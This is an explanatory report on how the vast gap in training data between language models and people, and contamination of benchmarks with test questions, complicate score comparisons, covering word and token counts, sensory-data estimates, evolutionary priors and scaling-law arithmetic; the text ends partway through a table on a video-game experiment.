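# Why training-data scale and contamination undermine comparisons between language models and human learners

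## What is being compared when a person and a language model take the same test?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of written language from an enormous collection of text. It answers questions, writes essays and produces computer code by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models. Developers often give their models tests made for people and publish the results beside human scores. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as the most prominent case. It lists the model's results on university and law school entrance exams next to the distribution of human scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, leading models had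 by the end of 2025 scored over 90% on undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law and over 80% on a graduate-level science test.

A person with those scores would be highly capable. It is harder to say whether a model with the same scores is, because models are trained on thousands to hundreds of thousands of times more language than any person takes in. The test questions may also have been in the training text, and developers seldom disclose its full contents.

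### How developers train and test a model

Researchers count training data in tokens, the pieces that software cuts text into before a model can process it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English: 100 tokens are roughly 75 words.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token across billions or trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce its errors. Post-training covers the later stages, which make the pretrained model usable. Developers supply worked examples, reward the answers that human raters prefer, or apply reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model attempts problems many times and is rewarded when an automatic check accepts its answer. Mathematics and programming suit this last method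 well and are also popular test subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training and to the extra computing that models now use for each answer.

Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its developer says no text entered its training data. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released on September 1, 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026. Some developers publish a second date that is easy to confuse with the first. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, and a training data cutoff of January 2026. The training data includes some text from the months in between, so anyone who wants to be sure that a question is new to the model has to go by the later date.

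A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with each other or with people. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces benchmarks to general readers as standardized tests for AI. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark more exactly as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon nobody can observe directly. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the right one.

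The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. The result of the comparison depends on who is in that group, since a model that scores 80% might beat hurried volunteers but lose to specialists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Only 32.4% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text and found a human baseline in 49, only one of which stated a time limit for the people answering.

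### From a score to an ability

Most comparisons rest on the inference that a test taker who scores well has the ability the test was built to measure. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score supports that inference. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence about construct validity.

With people the step usually holds up, because two things are true in the background that examiners rarely need to mention.

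One is that the test takers have had broadly similar experience. Test makers choose questions and interpret scores with a particular population in mind. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody would use the SAT, which is for older adolescents, to assess young children. Even within the right age group, a low score can result from a school never having taught the material. A briefing on AERA's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's rulebook, advises users of high-stakes tests to consider "opportunity to learn" as a cause of the scores.

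The other is that the test takers have not seen the questions. An optician cannot use an eye chart to test a patient who has memorised it. Examination boards keep their papers secret for the same reason.

Sühr and colleagues state what a fair comparison between groups requires in the form that psychologists use, a condition called measurement invariance. Write X for the answers to a test, ξ for the underlying ability, and g for the group to which a test taker belongs. Then, for every level of ability y and every group g,

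F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, once the ability is fixed, the group makes no difference to the answers one should expect. Now let the groups be people and language models. If a model's training data held the answers, its expected score is higher than that of a person with the same ability, and the equation fails. It can fail just as badly when the model has had vastly more practice on one kind of question, since that practice may lift the score on those questions and do little for others that call on the same ability.

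Sühr and colleagues demonstrate their objection with a personality questionnaire, where no answer is right or wrong. The objection has less force against an arithmetic test, where the correct answers are the same for a person and a model. But another of their arguments also applies to arithmetic. Rankings of machine learning models tend to carry over from one test to another only when all the models learned from the same data. People and language models never learn from the same data, so a model that scores higher than people on one test may score lower than them on a similar one.

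### The data gap and contamination

The data gap is the difference between the amount of language a model is trained on and the amount a person hears and reads. It undermines the assumption that the model and the person have had similar experience. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. It undermines the assumption that the questions are new to the test-taker. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, count paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from a question as contamination, since any of these can give the answer away without repeating the question's wording. Either problem can occur alone, but they often occur together, because the more text a developer collects, the more likely that text is to include a given test.

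A test can be free of contamination even when the model has had far more data than the people it is compared with. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tests a model on clues from the American television show *Jeopardy!* that aired after the model's training had ended, so those broadcasts cannot have been in the training data. The model has still trained on far more text than any contestant could read.

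A more telling case comes from the wug test, a grammar test in which the test taker inflects an invented word, as in one wug, two wugs. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a new test of this kind, given to people and models in several languages. In English, the best model scored 100% and people averaged 84.8%. In Greek and Catalan, which have far fewer speakers and far less text online, the models generally did no better than people. A model has little to remember about an invented word, yet the amount of text available in a language still seems to affect its score. This pattern is only suggestive, because the test covered a handful of languages and other differences between them could contribute.

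Conversely, if someone trained a small model on about as much language as a child hears but included the test and its answers in the training data, there would be almost no data gap, but the score would be worthless. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a milder case, a small model trained on 100 million tokens plus a tiny amount of data aimed at particular grammatical constructions. On one test of reflexive pronouns (words like "herself"), it scored 78.9%, while Llama 3 70B, a much larger model trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%. The added data was closer to coaching than to leaked answers, but a reader could not tell from the two scores alone which model had trained on more data.

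### Two scores of 80%

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 out of 100 questions right on a logical reasoning test. The person may have worked the answers out. She may instead have spent a year on practice papers, learning to recognise each type of question and apply the trick that solves it. Or a friend who sat the test last week may have told her what was on it.

All of this could be true of the model too. It may have a general method for drawing conclusions. It may have had long practice on the same type of problem, through worked solutions in pretraining or repeated attempts in post-training. Or the questions may have been in its training data. But an outsider can rule out less for the model than for the person. The person can practise for only so many hours in a year, and the examiners know whether the paper was kept secure. For most leading models, nobody outside the company can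 tell how much the model practised or rule out that it saw the questions.

Mixtures are likely, and a little arithmetic shows how much one number can hide. Say a test taker remembers the answers to a share m of the questions and works out a share r of the rest. Then

score = m + (1 − m) × r.

If m is zero, a score of 80% means that the test taker can solve 80% of such questions. If m is a half, the true figure is 60%, and if m is three-quarters it is only 20%. (The formula assumes perfect recall, and that the remembered questions are no easier than the others.)

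To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the test. New questions of the same type, written after the training cutoff, remove the benefit of memory. A familiar task under an unfamiliar rule, such as sorting words by an alphabet in a new order, also removes much of the benefit of practice. The explanations then predict different results:

| What produced the 80% | New questions, same type | Familiar task, unfamiliar rule |
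|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Score holds | Score mostly holds |
| Long practice on the type | Score holds | Score falls |
| Memory of the questions | Score falls | Score falls |

Real results are seldom this clear. New questions may be harder, and an unfamiliar alphabet slows everyone down, so people have to take the changed versions too. Only the part of a model's drop in score that exceeds the human drop points to memory or narrow practice. Practice is not cheating, and nobody thinks less of a mathematician for having solved thousands of problems. Researchers need to find out how far the skill extends beyond the problems practiced.

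A drop in the score can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's mistaken beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. A pretrained model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one. A single pass or failure is therefore not enough to show whether a person or model has an ability.

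### Three claims from one result

How all this affects a comparison depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, and three different conclusions are often described in the same way.

The most modest claim is that the model matches people on this test. Supporting it requires two scores obtained under comparable conditions and a decent human baseline. The claim concerns only how many answers were right, so it remains true even if the whole test was in the training data, but it is no longer interesting because the model's score then predicts nothing about how it would do on other questions.

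A bolder claim is that the model has the ability the test is meant to measure. Contamination is the main threat to this claim, because the claim extends to questions the model has never seen. The data gap matters less, since a person who took ten years to learn a skill that a friend learned in one still has the skill. The claim also does not require the model to work the way a person does. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against assuming that models work like people, because they often fail in ways that people do not, which suggests that similar scores can come from different mechanisms.

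The claim that the model shows how people learn needs the most support. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, notes that a single experiment can be used to draw conclusions about a model or about human cognition, depending on the researcher's initial question. The usual argument about learning is an existence proof. If a model acquires an ability from text alone, then learning from the statistics of text is sufficient for that ability. Ong stresses, however, that a model's failure does not prove that what it lacks is necessary, because a later model may succeed without it.

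Even when a model passes a test, the result shows only what can be learned from the data that model had. If the model needed a thousand lifetimes of reading, its success doesn't show that a child could learn the same thing from one childhood. And if it passed by recalling the test, it may not have learned the ability at all. Ong's example is the Sally-Anne task, a story in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the child has to say where the absent character will look for it. Psychologists have published that story, with its answer, for decades.

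## How much more language does a model see than a person?

Researchers estimate how many words a person hears and reads between birth and adulthood by recording families for a time, counting the words in the recordings and scaling up. These estimates are rough, but the gap between people and models is so large that an error of a factor of two or three on the human side hardly matters.

### Counting a person's words

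Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates upper and lower bounds on how many words a person hears and reads. At the high end, a child hears about 1 million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and more than 200 million by twenty. Frank assumes that a keen reader finishes two or three books a week at 100,000 words each, which adds roughly 10 million words a year. With 10 to 15 years of such reading, a 20-year-old may have taken in 400 million words in total. At the low end, a child in a home with little talk hears about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five and around 30 million by twenty if she reads nothing.

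These bounds rest on a handful of recording projects. Frank cites Roy and colleagues (2015), who recorded a single child at home, for the high figure, and Bergelson and colleagues (2019), who compared recordings of North American babies from several collections, for the low one. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) used software to count adult words in all-day recordings of American children between two months and four years old, and found a few million words a year. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, rely on that work to estimate an American child's total at under 100 million words by the onset of adolescence. Their figure fits within Frank's range, since his monthly rates give 14 million to 144 million words by age twelve, excluding reading.

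All three projects recorded very young children, so any estimate for later childhood, such as how many words a ten-year-old hears in a classroom or from a television, is an extrapolation. Roy and colleagues recorded a researcher's son, whose home may not have been typical. Software that counts adult speech misses what brothers and sisters say. It is probably safest to trust these estimates only to within a factor of ten, which is also about the difference between a talkative home and a quiet one.

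### Counting a model's tokens

Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, is a good reference point because Meta published how much data it was trained on. The total is usually given as 15 trillion tokens. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* quotes Meta's exact figure for the largest version, 15.6 trillion.

Several developers have since gone higher. *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025) gives 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4 and up to 35 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen coding models. Microsoft AI (2026) reported 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1. SGLang's *Ling-2.5-1T*, a guide to running the Chinese model of that name, gives 29 trillion, up from 20 trillion for the previous version. But at least one recent large model used fewer. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens.

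The Chinese developer MiniMax has announced a figure well above the rest. When it released its M3 model in June 2026, it wrote that it could now scale its training data "to the order of 100 trillion tokens". That figure describes how much its data pipeline can supply, and the data mix text with images and other material, so it does not mean 100 trillion tokens of language.

The developers of the best-known models do not publish totals. European Union law now requires them to release a summary of their training content, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the official form gives sizes only in broad ranges, to protect trade secrets. The highest of the three ranges for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI selected it in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as did Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude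 Opus 5. Maynard compared eleven such filings and found six models in the top range, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro family and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. SmolLM3 was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). An outsider could not tell from the form whether GPT-6 Astra trained on about as much text as SmolLM3 or ten times more.

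Some summaries are hard to find. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index that tracks compliance with the law, lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models for which its compilers found no summary, though they believe the law requires one.

### The ratio

Developers usually report training data in tokens, so we have to convert tokens to words to compare it with what a person hears. At 75 words per 100 tokens, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are about 11.25 trillion words. A child who hears a million words a month would need more than 900,000 years to hear that many.

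For a 12-year-old who has taken in 100 million words, the ratio is

(15 × 10¹² × 0.75) ÷ 10⁸ = 112,500.

For Frank's well-read 20-year-old, with 400 million words, it is about 28,000. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens doubles both figures.

| Person | Words so far | Llama 3 (15 trillion tokens) | A model with 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, quiet home | 6 million | 1,900,000 times more | 3,800,000 times more |
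| Age 5, talkative home | 60 million | 190,000 | 380,000 |
| Age 12 | 100 million | 110,000 | 225,000 |
| Age 20, quiet home, no reading | 30 million | 375,000 | 750,000 |
| Age 20, talkative home, keen reader | 400 million | 28,000 | 56,000 |

The conversion from tokens to words is rough because each developer splits text with its own software, called a tokenizer, and the pieces differ in size. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer can pack several words into one token. Its developers count 12.5 trillion tokens of training data and estimate that other tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Training text also includes computer code as well as ordinary language. Code made up 17% of Llama 3's training text, according to Wilcox and colleagues. Leaving it out lowers the ratio for the 12-year-old from 112,500 to about 93,000, a small correction compared with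 the tenfold uncertainty about how much language children hear.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were each trained on at least ten trillion tokens, or 7.5 trillion words. That is at least 75,000 times as much text as the 12-year-old has heard and read. A maximum can't be calculated for either model.

In 2023, Frank estimated that language models receive 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as people do. His comparison used GPT-3, at 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, at 1 trillion. The larger training totals now on record are 30 to 70 times GPT-3's, while the amount children hear has barely changed. Any quoted ratio should therefore come with the name of the model and the person's age.

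A larger number has been in circulation since June 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour and so reaches roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He sets this against models trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". His own inputs mostly give less:

10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000  
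100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000.

A millionfold gap would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, far more than any of the totals above. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also seems to have confused words with tokens. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, 2,000 words an hour comes to 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens, which lowers the two results to roughly 36,000 and 360,000. (His hourly rate works out at just under a million words a month, so his typical person matches Frank's upper bound.) The gap does reach a millionfold or more between current models and young children who hear very little speech.

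### Are words the right unit?

When a child hears the word "dog" with a barking dog in front of her, she also sees, hears and smells the dog, but a word count includes only the word. On the other hand, the child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound, whereas a model receives text that is already divided up. Hearing a word and reading a token are therefore different kinds of experience, and some researchers think a fair comparison should count everything that reaches the senses.

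Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known attempt in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He counted in bytes, the standard unit of computer storage. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. LeCun let each carry 10 bytes a second and assumed that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by her fourth birthday:

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

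For the model, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the four-year-old has received almost 60 times *more* data than the model.

The result depends heavily on LeCun's figure of 10 bytes a second for each optic nerve fibre. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured the signals that guinea pig retinas send out and estimated that a human eye transmits about 10 million bits (1.25 million bytes) a second, which is roughly one-eighth of LeCun's rate per fibre. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene. If the second eye adds 20% to the first, the child takes in 1.5 million bytes a second through her eyes, and her total at age four drops to 86 trillion bytes. That is still about four times as much data as LeCun's model receives, but only slightly more than a model trained on 35 trillion tokens receives. By the age of twelve, after some 55,000 waking hours,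 she has received about 300 trillion bytes, roughly four times as much as that larger model. Sound and touch would add something to her total.

Patel also counts the senses, but he estimates that everything a person takes in by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far fewer than the 15 trillion a model sees. The estimates differ because they assign such different numbers of tokens to a second of sight. Spread over 18 years of waking life, 100 billion tokens is about 260 a second, while Koch's measurements, at LeCun's 2 bytes a token, imply 750,000 a second. Neither rate measures how much a child can learn from a second of looking. Much of what she sees today is what she saw yesterday, and a byte count includes it in full each time.

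Many current models train on more than text, and if we count what a child sees, we should count a model's images and video too. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra reports the largest size category for images (more than 1 billion), audio (more than 1 million hours) and video (more than 1 million hours). A million hours is 18 times as long as a 12-year-old has been awake. However, OpenAI says it used the audio and video partly as transcripts and captions, so the model may not have processed a million hours of moving pictures. Claude Opus 5 trained on images and text but, according to Anthropic, not on audio or video.

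| What is counted | Person | Model | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Age 12: 100 million | Llama 3: 11 trillion | Model, about 110,000 times |
| Tokens, with the senses, on Patel's estimate | Young adult: about 100 billion | Llama 3: 15 trillion | Model, about 150 times |
| Bytes, at LeCun's rate for the eye | Age 4: 1,150 trillion | 10 trillion tokens: 20 trillion | Child, almost 60 times |
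| Bytes, at Koch's rate for the eye | Age 4: 86 trillion | 10 trillion tokens: 20 trillion | Child, about 4 times |
| Hours awake, or hours of video | Age 12: 55,000 | GPT-6 Astra: over 1 million | Model, at least 18 times |

So the gap can shrink to almost nothing or reverse depending on the unit, and the sensible unit depends on the test. People learn the facts and arguments in a law exam almost entirely through language, so words are the fair unit there. But a child asked whether a stack of boxes will topple has seen many things fall over, while a model trained only on text has seen none. Word counts exaggerate the model's advantage on questions of that kind, whether or not sensory experience explains how children learn language from so few words.

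### What the totals leave out

Some published totals for models give the size of a text collection, while others give the number of tokens processed during pretraining, so a passage shown twice counts twice. If a developer reports a collection of 20 trillion tokens and trains a model on it twice, the model has processed 40 trillion tokens. Developers do repeat text, usually the parts they consider best, and up to about four passes over the same text improve a model almost as much as an equal amount of new text would. Like collection sizes, the human estimates leave out repetition, such as when people reread books or go over conversations in their heads.

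The headline figure also usually leaves out post-training, which uses far less data than pretraining. The developers of SmolLM3, a small model, used 37.5 billion distinct tokens for post-training, about a third of one percent of the pretraining total, and the developers of the open Olmo 3 models used 45 billion. But 37.5 billion tokens are 28 billion words, so even without pretraining, SmolLM3 would have seen 70 times as many words as Frank's well-read 20-year-old has ever heard or read.

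A model also produces text for itself during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Patel estimates that it makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each problem, where a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. These attempts are practice rather than language the model has read, so they fit badly into any count of input. They may not appear in the European filings either, since the form lets developers leave "dynamic datasets" out of their estimates and doesn't make clear whether text generated during training is one.

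Developers rarely publish how much of this practice their models do, but invented round numbers give an idea of the scale. Suppose a model makes 500 attempts at each of 50,000 mathematics problems and writes 4,000 tokens per attempt. It would produce 100 billion tokens of worked mathematics, with every answer checked automatically. A student solving twenty problems a day would need almost seven years to solve each one once.

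## Why do people need so much less language?

A 12-year-old speaks fluently and can learn the rules of a new board game in minutes, yet she has taken in only about a hundred-thousandth as much language as Llama 3. In researchers' terms, she has far better sample efficiency, meaning she needs less data to reach a given level of ability. Frank offers three explanations, which he thinks could all be true at once. Evolution may give children a head start, their senses may help them understand words, and they may learn more because people talk with them. Other writers add brain size. Nobody has yet measured how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

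### What evolution could pass on

Animals can do some things before they have had a chance to learn them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) gives the examples of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea and human fetuses recognising face-like shapes in the womb. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that young animals learn fast because their brains are highly structured at birth. If he is right, a child's experience is only the last stage of a much longer process that includes evolution, and a count of the words she has heard leaves out the earlier stages.

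The main objection is that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. It has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, which makes the whole genome 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that the largest current models have about 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those take up 10 terabytes, some 13,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is also too small to specify the brain's wiring connection by connection. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome.

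So a child's genes can't encode anything like a finished model, but they can encode a compact recipe for building a brain that learns well, much as a knitting pattern for a large blanket fits on one page. Zador calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) describes evolution as an outer loop around the learning each animal does in its lifetime, and proposes that the small genome forces evolution towards simple circuits that an animal can reuse when its surroundings change.

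Patel accepts that evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the quantities that a learner tries to reduce, but he thinks the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime. Inborn rewards such as curiosity could also matter. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche points to Atari games in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring a point. Programs failed at these games for years, until researchers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. One program with such a reward, Agent57, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set.

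Most of what people inherit is probably a general way of learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, observes that people learn string theory with the same machinery that evolution shaped for hunting on the savanna.

Patel also objects that if pretraining on trillions of tokens only makes up for the evolution a model never had, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as easily as an educated adult does. He says it does not. An adult programmer can learn a new language without a hundred professors, while AI developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have. This is a good argument, but the evidence for it is weak. Patel cites job advertisements from the companies that supply these examples. The advertisements show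 how much data developers buy, but developers may be buying more than models need.

### Senses and conversation

By some counts, a child's eyes take in more data than all of a large model's training text. Frank suggests that this experience gives words something to refer to. When a parent points at a striped, horse-like animal and says "zebra", the child already knows about animals and can attach the new word to a category she has. A model trained only on text has to learn what a zebra is from sentences about zebras.

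People born blind are a problem for any explanation based on the amount of sensory data. In a comment on Knoche's essay, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, roughly estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain is visual. Someone born blind misses nearly all the usual sensory data but still grows up about as capable as anyone else, except at things that require sight. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar point about blind and deaf people. He thinks they do worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

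Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than his estimate for a typical person. But he gives no count, and sign languages are full languages, so a deaf child with signing parents may not be short of language. The case of blindness is more convincing, but it only counts against explanations based on the quantity of data. A blind child still holds a cup while she hears the word "cup", so touch can give her some of the information that other children get from sight.

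Branwen also argues that training models on images as well as text has not greatly changed how fast they improve with more data. The variety of the data may matter more than its volume. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of language models as a tool for linguistics, discusses a suggestion by one commentator, Lampinen, that internet text is less diverse than what children learn from, and treats it as a question for future experiments.

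Children also influence what they learn. In 2025 Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues proposed that this is the key to how fast children learn language. *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Lancaster University's account of the proposal, says that children point at what interests them, crawl towards new toys and put things in their mouths, adapting as they go. A model in pretraining does not influence which text it receives next.

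In theory, learners who choose what to learn can need far less data. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a metre-long ruler where the colour changes from red to blue. If she chooses where to look, she can halve the remaining stretch each time and find the point to within a millimetre in ten looks. If she looks at random places, she would need something like a thousand. A toddler who asks "what's that?" about the things she can't name may have some of this advantage.

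Branwen doubts that real children choose so well, since they will happily watch the same video hundreds of times. As a boy, he spent weeks jumping into the first pit in a Mario game because he liked the noise. Rowland's proposal combines a wide range of research on how children learn, but it doesn't measure how much less data a child needs when learning that way.

Frank also mentions that adults simplify their speech for children, using fewer words and shorter sentences. This part of the explanation looks weaker, because studies that *Baby Scale* (2026) cites found that children learn more from speech with complex sentences and a varied vocabulary. The content of the data does matter for models. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, training a small model on examples of one grammatical construction often raised its scores on related ones too. But parents don't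 choose their sentences to fill gaps in a child's grammar, so we can't infer much from this result about ordinary family talk.

### Would a model as big as a brain need less data?

Larger models learn more from the same text, so the brain's size might explain why people need so much less language. If Patel's guess is right, the brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters. This comparison of size assumes that one synapse counts as one parameter, which is very uncertain.

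In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the added loss from having limited parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from having limited data. Researchers find the constants A, B, E, a and b by fitting the formula to real training runs. The exponents a and b determine how fast the added losses shrink as N and D grow.

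The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if its developer has divided a fixed amount of computing between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. At that point, making the model 1% bigger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged. The extra size lowers the first penalty by about a percent of itself, and the missing data raises the second by about b percent of itself. These two changes have to cancel:

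a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, so A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b.

Now give the model infinitely many parameters. Its size penalty disappears, so it can reach the old loss with a smaller amount of data, D′:

B/D′^b = A/N^a + B/D^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

Rearranging gives the saving in data:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the original constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give a factor of about 7. The factor is the same for a compute-optimal model of any size, because N, D, A, B and E all drop out. These figures assume an infinitely large network, but a brain is finite. A network 20 times larger than a compute-optimal model would need about a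 quarter of the data.

This is Patel's main argument, though he rounds the saving up to a factor of 10. That is tiny beside a gap of many thousands, so he concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". He adds that other constants would not change this conclusion, which seems right. If b stays at 0.28, an infinitely large network saves a factor of 1,000 only when a is about 0.05, a seventh of the fitted value. With an exponent that low, extra parameters help so slowly that a network 20 times larger would save only a factor of eight.

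The saving is larger for a model trained on more data than is compute-optimal. Developers often do this on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run. The compute-optimal ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, while Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put current practice at up to 2,000. For such models the general formula is

D/D′ = (1 + size penalty ÷ data penalty)^(1/b).

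Two versions of Llama 3 show the difference, using the corrected constants:

| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Saving with infinite size | Tokens still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 0.044 | 0.031 | 11 times | 1.4 trillion |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.173 | 0.032 | 166 times | 90 billion |

The small model's size limits its performance so much that an infinitely large model could match it with far less text. But the larger model would still need 90 billion tokens, nearly 700 times as much language as the 12-year-old has taken in.

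There are good reasons to distrust the formula this far from the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann's models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters, and a 12-year-old's 100 million words, about 133 million tokens, are less than a thirtieth of the smallest training set. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits poorly when a model has very few tokens for its size. The worst cases had under 0.4 tokens per parameter, while the child has about one token for every 750,000 synapses.

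Small differences in how a curve is fitted can become large when the curve is extended beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the same formula to four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard one. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the alternatives' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

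A more direct test is to train oversized models on a small amount of text. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, about as much language as a child in a talkative home has heard by the age of twelve. With standard methods, making the models larger soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, or learning quirks of their training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values fixed this. Extrapolating to infinite size, the researchers estimated that their improved method needed 2.3 times less data than the best standard one, and 5.2 times less when they averaged the predictions of many separately trained models. The best ensemble they actually trained, made of five models, needed 3.75 times less.

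These savings start from a different baseline than the Chinchilla calculation, but they are similarly small. Perhaps very large networks need a different kind of training before their size helps. Branwen proposes training an enormous network in very large steps on a small, varied set of data, though he marks the idea as "unlikely".

The formula measures a model's loss on internet text, which a child has no need to match. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seemed to predict the next token better than people do, though it was far worse at almost everything else. Some of a large model's data may go towards predicting details that people never learn to predict.

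### Is the comparison fair?

Knoche thinks the puzzle rests largely on unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, while a driving program may start with almost nothing. Knoche argues that most of the apparent gap disappears once we allow for such differences, and that known methods could close most of the rest, though they would usually need more computing.

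His case draws on an experiment that kept people from using some of their experience. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, and takes a key to a door. They made several versions with the same layout and solution but different graphics, and had 120 people play each one without instructions.

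| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of the key, door, enemies and spikes | 4.3 minutes |
| Background that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| The same background, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding which ones mattered | 7.7 minutes |
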